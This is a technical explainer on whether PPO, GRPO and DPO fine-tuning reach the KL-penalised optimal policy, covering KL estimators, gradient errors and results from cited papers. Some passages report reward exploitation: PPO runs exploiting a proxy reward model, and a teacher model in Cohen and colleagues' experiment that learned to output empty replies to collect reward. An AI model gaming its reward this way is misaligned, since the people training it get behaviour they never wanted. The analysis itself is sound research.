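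GRPO's normalisation adds two weighting factors that the exact gradient doesn't have, and these can change the final policy as well as the path training takes to it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives the same reward difference more weight on some prompts than on others. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer.

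Finally, developers often stop training when test scores level off, and penalised rewards may still be far from equal across responses at that point.

### Three estimators of the KL

Both algorithms estimate the KL from sampled responses. Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The usual estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 note, are

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½·(log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k1 is the standard estimate from the previous section, and k3 is the nonnegative variant. Both are unbiased, because the ρ − 1 that k3 adds averages to zero. k2 is never negative either, but it is biased. In practice developers compute the estimator at each token and add up the results.

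An accurate estimate of the KL can still give the wrong gradient. The weights affect the average of an estimator k in two ways: they change its value on a given response, and they change which responses the model samples. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k·∇log π]

PPO puts the KL in the reward, which treats k as a fixed number and keeps only the second term of the gradient. GRPO puts it in the loss, which keeps only the first term because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that differentiating a KL estimate in the loss is generally incorrect, and that several open-source projects do it.

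The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. Putting k1 in the reward omits only this term, so the gradient is still exact. If k1 is in the loss instead, this term is the penalty's whole gradient, so the penalty has no average effect for any β.

For k3 in the loss, the average gradient is −Σ π_ref(y)·∇log π(y). This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), whereas the objective uses KL(π‖π_ref). For k3 in the reward, the average gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). Lowering this penalty therefore pushes KL(π_ref‖π) up. Because that divergence has no upper limit, a model can keep gaining by making the reference model's responses less and less likely.

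Although k2 is a biased estimator, it has the right gradient when used in the loss, because ∇k2 = log(π/π_ref)·∇log π. This holds if k2 applies to the whole response. Summing k2 over tokens instead gives a gradient that leaves out how early tokens affect the penalties on later ones. Tang and Munos also describe this kind of error and call the result a partial gradient at best.

| Estimator and place | What the penalty lowers, on average | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
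|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k2 in loss, whole response | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Not tested |
| k3 in reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |

### A different optimum

Setting the gradient to zero shows where training with k3 in the loss should settle. If samples are fresh and advantages are not divided by a standard deviation, the optimum satisfies

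π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − r̄)/β)

where r̄ is the trained model's own average reward. The tilted distribution has an exponential where this formula has 1/(1 − x). The two functions are nearly equal for small x, so the optima are close when β is large compared with the differences in reward. They separate as β shrinks. In the four-response example from the first section, the results are:

| | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | k3 in loss, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 | k3 in loss, β = 0.25 |
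|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0.062 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.094 | 0.074 |
| Response C | 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| Response D | 2 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.856 | 0.827 |

At β = 1, the best response is twice as likely as it should be. At β = 0.25, the worst response is about twenty times as likely as it should be, because KL(π_ref‖π) heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to responses the reference model often writes. The approximation gap is only 0.11 nats in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Responses with equal reward keep their reference odds under both formulas, so comparing those odds can't reveal the error. A plot of log-ratio against reward would reveal it, since the points fall on a curve rather than a straight line.

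### Does the choice of estimator matter in real training?

Shah and colleagues first checked the gradients on a toy model of binary sequences, where they could compute the exact answer. Only putting k1 in the reward gave gradients with low bias. They then trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with fresh samples. They used four values of β from 0.05 to 1 and sampled five responses per problem.

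With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at β = 1. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no KL penalty, as expected if the penalty has no effect on average. Shah and colleagues suggest that the penalty still adds noise to each update, which could explain the instability. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partially or completely at every β.

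Training was stable both with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better final models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage over k3 in the loss for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the advantage was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the science questions.

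These experiments support the gradient analysis quite well, because the two configurations with the strangest effective penalties were also the ones that failed. They provide less evidence about whether the better configuration reaches π*, because Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not distance from the tilted distribution. The comparison at equal β is also not quite fair, since the same β doesn't restrain a model equally under different divergences. Lower values of β generally gave higher accuracy, so some of the difference in accuracy could come from the strength of the penalty.

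They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle using stale samples, which came from versions of the model up to 20 updates old. At β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss again kept training stable, while runs with no penalty were unstable. Evidently, a KL penalty can stabilize training even when its gradient is wrong.

### GRPO's stationary policy

GRPO combines k3 in the loss with division by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the distributions at which this combination stops changing. They ignore clipping, treat each response as a unit and let the probabilities vary freely. A distribution is stationary if it is the best next policy when π_old is that same distribution. For large groups, any response that keeps some probability must satisfy

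π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − r̄)/(β·σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of reward under the trained model. This is the formula for k3 in the loss with β·σ in place of β, so the effective penalty depends on how much the model's rewards vary. With a verifiable reward, the penalty weakens as the model masters a prompt, because σ falls from 0.5 when the model is right half the time to about 0.1 when it is right 99 per cent of the time.

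In a group of two responses, the smallest possible, the advantage is +1 for the response with the higher reward and −1 for the other, or zero for both if they tie. The advantage therefore depends on which reward is higher, but not on how large the difference is.

Vojnovic and Yun solve both cases for a question with two possible answers. Because the multiplier depends only on reward, their solutions also give the total probability of a correct response when the reward is 1 or 0. At β = 0.25 they compare with the tilted distribution as follows:

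| Reference model correct | Tilted | GRPO, pairs | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 75% | 94% |
| 10% | 86% | 78% | 95% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁴, or about 55, on every prompt, but GRPO's multiplier varies widely between prompts. For pairs, the effective β rises from about 0.18 on the hardest prompts in the table to 0.60 on the easiest. For large groups, it lies between 0.14 and 0.24. If a model were trained to GRPO's stationary point, its slope of log-ratio against reward would therefore vary between prompts, contrary to the prediction that it is the same for all of them.

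The difference is largest for answers that the reference model almost never gives. At β = 0.04, a default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from Hugging Face's TRL training library, the stationary policy of large-group GRPO answers correctly at least 99.8 per cent of the time on any prompt that the reference model has some chance of answering correctly. If that chance is one in a trillion, the tilted distribution raises it to only about 7 per cent. A real run would never sample such an answer and could not learn it, so a finite run from the reference model may not end at the stationary policy.

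Vojnovic and Yun also show which changes would restore the exponential. Multiplying k3 by w, the ratio of new to old probability, makes the penalty the intended KL(π‖π_ref). For pairs of responses with a verifiable reward, this change alone gives exactly the tilted distribution. For large groups, dividing by σ still distorts the optimum. The optimal probability of the better answer is 1 when β is small enough, and there can be two optima when β is large. Removing the division as well gives a tilted distribution with a slightly larger β, about 14 per cent larger in groups of eight, because each response counts towards the group mean that GRPO subtracts from its reward.

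In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify the same missing factor w at the token level and build it into a family of methods called RPG. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 14,000 mathematics problems. After 400 steps, the model trained with GRPO solved 37.5 per cent of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 33.5 per cent from the 2025 AIME. The model trained with one RPG variant solved 57.1 and 50.7 per cent, and the model trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant without the KL penalty, solved 54.4 and 44.7 per cent.

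The corrected KL could account for only part of the improvement over GRPO. The RPG runs also used a wider clipping range, filtered out problems that were too easy or too hard, and penalized overlong answers. DAPO's strong results suggest that these changes account for much of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also replace the reference model with the current model from time to time. Song and Zhu's result on training in rounds implies that the target moves further from the original reference model with each replacement, even with perfect updates. The scores therefore don't show how close any run came to a fixed tilted distribution.

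### Early evidence from the frontier

PPO with k1 in the reward has the right gradient when samples are fresh, so the remaining question is how well it optimises. The best-known evidence comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, so they could measure the true reward exactly. They recorded average reward and KL from the reference model every 100 steps in 22 training runs across several methods.

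DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. DPO trained only on pairs of reviews that the classifier had ranked. Rafailov and colleagues tried two implementations of PPO with the true reward, including one with normalised rewards and further tuning. No distribution can lie above the true frontier, so any PPO model below DPO's curve was not a tilted distribution for any β. PPO's shortfall relative to DPO is a lower bound on its distance from the optimum.

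This result is limited because GPT-2-large is small by current standards and the researchers had developed the winning method. Only the converged checkpoints test the prediction, since those from the middle of a run need not be on the frontier. The researchers also ran PPO with a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats instead of a fixed β.

When training has a target KL, a controller usually adjusts β as training proceeds. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, describes the controller used in the first work on learning from human feedback with language models. After each update, it raised β if the KL was above target and lowered it if the KL was below, by up to 2 per cent in either case. If β settles, the predicted optimum is the tilted distribution at that final value, so a frontier test is still valid even though β isn't specified in advance.

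Noisy gradient estimates are one likely reason for PPO's shortfall, since they kept many of Amini and colleagues' GPT-2 models from reaching the optimum. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the implementation rather than from a limit of reinforcement learning.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a different consequence of the penalty. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement, which they called the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then used PPO to train language models against the proxies. Gold reward rose at first and later fell as training exploited the proxy's errors. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting model, the curve fitted

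gold reward = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The curve describes a reward that the training didn't optimise, so its shape doesn't test whether the model is a tilt by the proxy.

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty coefficient β for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A larger penalty only made a run stop earlier along the curve, so they compared its effect to early stopping. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

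The penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised runs at the same KL, and the proxy is the reward in the formula. By the frontier test, the runs without a penalty were further from a tilted distribution at the same proxy reward. Equal gold reward at equal KL does not show that the penalty, and therefore the tilted distribution, makes no difference, because two models can match on both measures and still give quite different responses.

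Early stopping would reproduce the effect of the KL penalty exactly if training used natural-gradient ascent and the probabilities could vary freely. Natural-gradient ascent measures the size of an update by how much it changes the distribution, not the weights. Under these conditions, training on reward alone for time t gives a distribution proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(t·r(y)), which is the tilted distribution at β = 1/t. PPO only approximates natural-gradient ascent, and the difference in proxy reward suggests that the approximation was not close in these runs.

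The same experiments compared best-of-n with PPO runs that had no KL penalty. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence to reach the same proxy reward, so best-of-n was much nearer the frontier. The formula for best-of-n's KL can only overstate it, so any error from the formula would make PPO's true disadvantage larger than measured.

Jacob Hilton, one of the three researchers, had said earlier in 2022 that well-tuned PPO can work without a KL penalty in the reward, because PPO already limits how far the model moves from a recent version of itself. This limits how quickly the model changes, but it doesn't pull the model back towards the original reference model. With enough training, the model could drift any distance, so the limit doesn't define a tilted distribution for the model to reach.

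### Fixed penalties and fixed budgets

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the reference model and the student. They report that once PPO found a high-reward strategy, a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β had practically no effect on training. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the model never started to improve. They give no data for these attempts.

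The formula itself predicts something like this. Suppose a strategy has a probability of e⁻²⁰ under the reference model and its reward exceeds that of every alternative by R. Under the tilted distribution, its log-odds are about R/β − 20. Lowering β by about a fifth can then raise the strategy from 10 per cent of responses to 90 per cent. A researcher who tries a few widely spaced values of β would find that the penalty either prevents the strategy or fails to restrain it. Poor exploration could have contributed too, because PPO can't reinforce a strategy it never samples.

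Cohen and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit, designing the network so that its total KL from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then output nothing too, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. With the 10-nat limit, the teacher output nothing much of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 20-nat models 89 per cent of the time, and to those of the 10-nat models 85 per cent of the time.

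Most of the models' KL came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL. A small KL per token is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid such behavior in a long conversation. In longer episodes with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat models gave empty replies about as often as in shorter episodes, and the 20-nat models gave them more often.

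Concentrating KL early is compatible with the tilted distribution, which under a cap on total KL would also place the divergence wherever it gains the most reward. The clearest sign of a mismatch is that one of the four 10-nat runs, which the researchers discarded, earned much less reward than the others. All four had the same reward function, reference model and KL limit, and therefore the same optimum, so this run must have stopped well short of it.

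### Recipes without a penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models set β to zero. The formula for π* divides by β, so it doesn't apply to them. π* does approach a definite distribution as β approaches zero, but when the reward is binary, many distributions maximize expected reward, and an objective without a penalty doesn't favor this one over the others.

According to Lambert, developers moved from the early controllers to a small fixed β, and then many recipes for verifiable rewards dropped the KL term. Examples from 2026 include some prominent open models. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward,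 and they settled on β = 0.

One reason is that automatic checks are harder to exploit than learned reward models, so developers have less need to keep the model near its starting point. Instability is a more urgent problem for agents, because their tasks can take more than 20 turns and the software that generates responses may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the weights. Several recent methods therefore discard updates on tokens where the training model has moved too far from the model that sampled them. Like PPO's clipping, this limits drift from a recent model rather than from the original one.

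Lambert's account supports the claim that in 2026 training without a KL penalty (β = 0) is common for reasoning models and increasingly standard for agents. The account is based on examples of openly published recipes rather than a survey, so it can't be used to estimate a percentage. Open-instruct, a widely used open training codebase, still includes the penalty in the loss by default, with β = 0.05.

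A model trained without a KL penalty still has a measurable KL from its starting point. In a public run of GRPO on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, the reward rose over about a million episodes, while the KL rose and then fluctuated. Researchers could fit an effective β to such a model or measure its distance from the frontier, but a poor fit would not show that training failed to optimise its objective, because the objective did not include the KL.

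## Does direct preference optimization reach the predicted optimum?

PPO and GRPO optimise the KL-penalised objective by sampling responses and scoring them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) converts the formula for the objective's optimum into a loss that developers can minimise on a fixed set of comparisons. The two-stage alternative, usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses its scores to train the language model with PPO or a similar algorithm.

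### From the formula to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the tilted formula rearranged for the reward, r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. To connect rewards with human choices, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so β·log Z, which is the same for both responses, cancels. That removes the need for Z, the sum over all possible texts that makes π* so hard to compute.

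DPO puts the trained model π in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded choices probable. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, let the margin m be the log-ratio of w minus the log-ratio of l. The loss is

L(π) = −E[log σ(β·m)]

Each training step raises log π(w) and lowers log π(l), with a weight of β·σ(−β·m). The weight is β/2 for every pair at the start and shrinks as the margin m grows. If people choose w over l with probability p, and the data contain both outcomes in that proportion, the opposing updates cancel on average when σ(β·m) = p. That margin is (r(w) − r(l))/β, the same as in the tilted distribution.

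### When is the minimum the tilted distribution?

The loss has its minimum at π* under three conditions:

1. Human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward, and the data contain them in their true proportions.
2. The comparisons link every response that the reference model can produce, directly or through a chain of other comparisons.
3. Some setting of the network's weights equals π*.

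Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have identical optimal policies when Bradley–Terry holds. Their result concerns the exact minimum, so it applies to a trained model only if training reaches that minimum.

Rafailov and colleagues call β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the model's implicit reward and describe the trained model as the optimal policy for it. This is true of any model, even one with random weights, because tilting the reference model by a model's implicit reward always gives that same model. It is therefore not evidence that DPO works. Testing DPO requires a reward defined independently of the trained model, namely the one behind the preferences.

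### Preferences that always agree

Suppose the reference model gives two responses, a and b, equal probability, people prefer a 80 per cent of the time, and β = 1. The tilted distribution then assigns probability 0.8 to a. If the dataset has only five judgements of this pair, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five favour a. In that case, the loss keeps falling as the probability of b goes to zero. It is 0.22 at the correct margin of 1.39, 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

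No value of β prevents this. A larger β makes the loss flatten at a smaller margin, so a short training run drifts less, but the minimum is still at an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point with an example where the true preference is 0.8. The problem is nearly universal in practice because a typical dataset has two responses per prompt and one judgement between them. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) concludes that under these conditions the policy overfits regardless of the KL weight.

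A reward model trained on the same five judgements has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem because developers regularise the reward model and so underfit it. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can keep the policy close to the reference. DPO has no second stage in which to apply that penalty. Early stopping and sharing weights across prompts can both limit how far DPO moves the policy, but the final distribution then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

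Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, IPO, which drives the margin towards a finite value:

L(π) = E[(m − 1/(2β))²]

With five judgements for a, IPO stops at a margin of 0.5, where a has a probability of 0.62. IPO's optimum is also a tilted distribution, but the reward in its exponent is a response's average chance of being preferred to another response from the data. That reward can't exceed 1, so β still limits how far the model moves from the reference. An IPO model could match IPO's target perfectly and still be far from the Bradley–Terry target.

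### Preferences that no reward explains

Bradley–Terry also restricts which combinations of preference rates are possible. If people choose x over y 73 per cent of the time and y over z 73 per cent of the time, the two reward differences are 1 each, which implies that people choose x over z 88 per cent of the time. If they instead choose x over z 73 per cent of the time, their preferences still have a consistent order, but no reward reproduces all three rates. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts about two-thirds for the first two pairs and 80 per cent for x over z.

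Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure by adding up the log-odds of preference around each triangle of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when some reward explains the preferences. They bound DPO's excess loss by a term that shrinks as the network grows and a term that depends only on these sums. When preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, they also prove a lower bound proportional to the second term, so a larger network can't remove this part of the loss.

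This problem also affects Bradley–Terry reward models, which minimise the same loss as DPO. No true reward defines π* here, so the failure concerns the choice of target more than DPO's ability to reach it.

### Responses missing from the data

The loss depends only on the responses in the comparisons. In the four-response example at β = 1, suppose developers collect unlimited comparisons of A and B but none involving C or D. The loss is then lowest when B is 1.63 times as probable as A. The tilted distribution, which puts 0.24 on A and 0.39 on B, has this ratio, but so does a model that puts 0.024 on A, 0.039 on B and everything else on C.

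Which of these minima training reaches depends on how the network is built. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, training from the reference model would end with probabilities of about 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. Response D, the best of the four, would stay as rare as it was in the reference model. In a real network all responses share weights, so making B more likely and A less likely can also change the probabilities of C and D in either direction.

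RLHF also needs its reward model to generalise to responses C and D. But the policy produces these responses during training and the reward model scores them, so if a low-scoring response becomes more likely, training makes it less likely again. DPO has no such correction. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Xu and others, which found that DPO may settle on biased solutions that exploit responses outside the data.

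### Preferred responses that lose probability

Several groups noticed that during DPO training, preferred responses often become less probable along with the rejected ones. The loss permits this because it only rewards a wider margin between the two. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it also occurs on test data and calls this counter-intuitive.

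The tilted distribution can also lower the probability of a preferred response. It lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below β·log Z, and this threshold is never below the reference model's average reward. In the four-response example at β = 0.25, the threshold is 1.29, and response B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.094 even though B beats A in 73 per cent of comparisons.

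Average log-probabilities also fall. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, their average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any model that differs from the reference. In the four-response example, with winners chosen by the Bradley–Terry model, the exact optimum lowers the preferred responses' log-probability by an average of 2.35 nats at β = 0.25 and 0.04 nats at β = 1. A fall in the preferred responses' log-probability is therefore not evidence of a mismatch by itself, and detecting one requires checking which responses gained probability.

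Razin and colleagues used a very simple setting. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
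| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Both kinds contradict the formula. If "Yes" and "yes" have equal reward, their odds should stay fixed, but in the first row they changed enormously. And if "No" has a higher reward than "Yes", tilting cannot make "Yes" gain on "No". Each run has only one pair and one unanimous judgement, which breaks several of DPO's conditions, so these runs are better evidence of what DPO can do than of what it usually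 does.

The effect requires shared weights. If every response had its own score, a step on a single pair would always raise the preferred response's probability. A language model instead computes next-token probabilities by comparing one vector for the text so far with a vector for each token. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. That difference leaves out what the two vectors share, presumably including much of their negative meaning, so an unrelated or opposite token may lie further in that direction than "No" does.

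For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score how similar the two responses in a pair were. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with similarity scores that differed between sets. The probability of the preferred responses fell more when the pairs were more similar, and rose when they were least similar. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other had been proposed as an explanation, but it did not predict the falls.

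Their last experiment is closer to ordinary practice. They generated two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, using two chat models separately, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. A reward model broke ties. For over 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, so most pairs were similar. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar.

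This is strong evidence against a match with π*. Any reward that agrees with the labelling rule scores every refusal above every compliant answer, and tilting by such a reward can only raise the refusal rate, for any β. The failure depends on the data. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, refusal rates rose. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

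### When the network can't represent the target

The third condition fails if the network is too restricted. Shi and colleagues work out which method does better in that case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score each final policy by the KL-penalised objective under the true reward. The identity from the theory implies that a higher score means a smaller approximation gap.

| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model cannot |
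|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π* | Both reach π* | DPO reaches π*, RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot represent π* | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may win |

Their examples use three responses that are equally likely under the reference model. Two have a reward of 1 and the third has a reward of 0. In the first example, the policy is restricted so that the bad response's log-ratio is always the average of the good ones'. Raising one good response above the bad one therefore lowers the other good one below it by the same amount. The first change never improves DPO's loss by more than the second worsens it, so DPO returns the reference model for every β and every size of reward. RLHF can instead put nearly all the probability on one good response and almost none on the other. At β = 0.1, the objective is 0.67 for DPO's solution, 0.89 for RLHF's and 0.96 for π*.

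The approximation gap is 2.9 nats for DPO and 0.69 nats for RLHF, so RLHF optimises the objective better here. The forward KL, however, is 0.41 nats for DPO and 9.3 nats for RLHF, because DPO keeps both good answers while RLHF has almost eliminated one to which π* gives half its probability.

If the restriction is on the reward model instead of the policy, the reward model's best fit gives all three responses the same score. The reinforcement-learning stage then has no reward differences to optimise and returns the reference model. DPO, which has no separate reward model, recovers π* exactly.

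Shi and colleagues argue that matching π* is harder for a policy than scoring finished responses is for a reward model. At every token, the policy's probabilities must also reflect the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might continue, which is the quantity that the learned twists of Zhao and colleagues estimate. A policy is therefore more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, which favours RLHF. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) identifies a related weakness. DPO's solution is a compromise among the preference pairs, weighted by how often each appears in the data. When the network can't fit them all, collecting more comparisons of one pair changes the solution even if people's preferences are the same.

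Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2-large, using a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. As predicted, RLHF outperformed DPO when they froze half the policy's layers, and DPO (here in its online form, which trains on fresh samples) outperformed RLHF when they weakened the reward model. The experiments are small, with three random seeds each. Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's lead over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment to a weak reward model, but this can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also lost when it trained on the true reward.

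The earlier paper *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks more favourable to DPO when the true reward is outside the reward model's class. In that case, RLHF has a constant extra error, while lowering β reduces DPO's extra error. But Nika and colleagues measure reward without the KL penalty, so even π* counts as suboptimal. Lowering β also increases DPO's error from limited data, which is proportional to 1/(β·n) for n comparisons.

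### Objections to the target itself

Some criticisms of DPO apply just as much to the tilted distribution. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This fails if the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, specifically if

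log π_ref(w) − log π_ref(l) ≤ −(r(w) − r(l))/β

Their formula for when this happens is right, but it describes π* itself. In the four-response example at β = 1, people choose D over A 88 per cent of the time, yet π* gives A a probability of 0.24 and D 0.18. With accurate preference data, the DPO loss has its minimum at the same probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof of equivalence doesn't need the extra assumption either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues do identify a good reason to want a different target if the reference model is poor, and their method adds a constraint that changes the target.

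Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that if DPO improves a model on prompts where the reference model is bad, it must make the model worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Their definition of "ideal" can be any fixed policy. The tilted distribution has the same property, because it matches the reference model on a prompt only when every response has the same reward. An objection to this property is therefore an objection to the KL-penalised objective.

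### Does the implicit reward rank responses correctly?

A developer can test a DPO model on new comparisons by checking whether it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, or whether the preferred response has the higher log-ratio and therefore the higher implicit reward. The formula predicts success only on the second test, because π* can leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one.

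Chen and others found in 2024 that DPO and similar methods often improve preference accuracy only modestly. Wills and colleagues suggest that the reference model's influence may be part of the reason. Razin and colleagues describe Chen's work as showing that DPO can fail to correct how a model ranks the two responses. Insofar as that ranking is based on raw probabilities, an exact tilt with a moderate β would fail in the same way.

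Wills and colleagues therefore study the second kind of accuracy. They show that its shortfall from the best possible value is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. This bound guarantees good ranking as the excess loss approaches zero, but it is loose in practice, since an excess loss of 0.02 nats allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

In most later comparisons, the implicit reward does worse than a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues trained both from the same GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and the separate reward model did better as data became scarcer. They cite similar results by Razin and others on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and others in which the implicit reward generalised significantly worse to new kinds of data.

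Shi and colleagues' explanation is that the true reward may be simple even when the implicit reward isn't. They construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can use this sparsity to achieve an error proportional to k·log d/n. DPO's error is proportional to d/n because its first-token probabilities must also account for the reference model's second-token probabilities, which depend on all the features. The reward model has this advantage only with an estimator designed to find sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training does not use.

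A different team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), also report direct evidence of a distorted implicit reward in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They generated several responses per prompt from a DPO model and picked those with the highest and lowest implicit reward. The highest-reward responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-reward ones, although the original preference data had almost no length difference. Picking extremes exaggerates any bias, but a bias this large suggests that the model had learned something other than the reward behind its data.

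### Does fresh data close the gap?

Defenders of DPO usually argue that many of these failures come from training on a fixed dataset. In online DPO, developers repeatedly sample pairs from the current model and obtain new labels. If probability moves to a bad response, that response is soon sampled and labelled as worse than another, which restores the second condition where it matters most.

Shi and colleagues make this defence precise. The gradient of online DPO approximates that of the KL-penalised objective when pairs are drawn in a particular way from mixtures of the current and reference models. The approximation is good when the implicit reward is already close to the true one and the rewards are small. In their GPT-2 experiments, the gap between online DPO and RLHF widened as they scaled the reward from 0.4 to 4.

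Fresh data doesn't help if the policy is too restricted. In a version of the three-response example with a reward of 12 and β = 1, online DPO returns the reference model, like ordinary DPO, while RLHF finds a better policy. But if the reward model and the policy have the same restrictions, online DPO can do better than both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because it concentrates its limited capacity on the responses the model currently gives.

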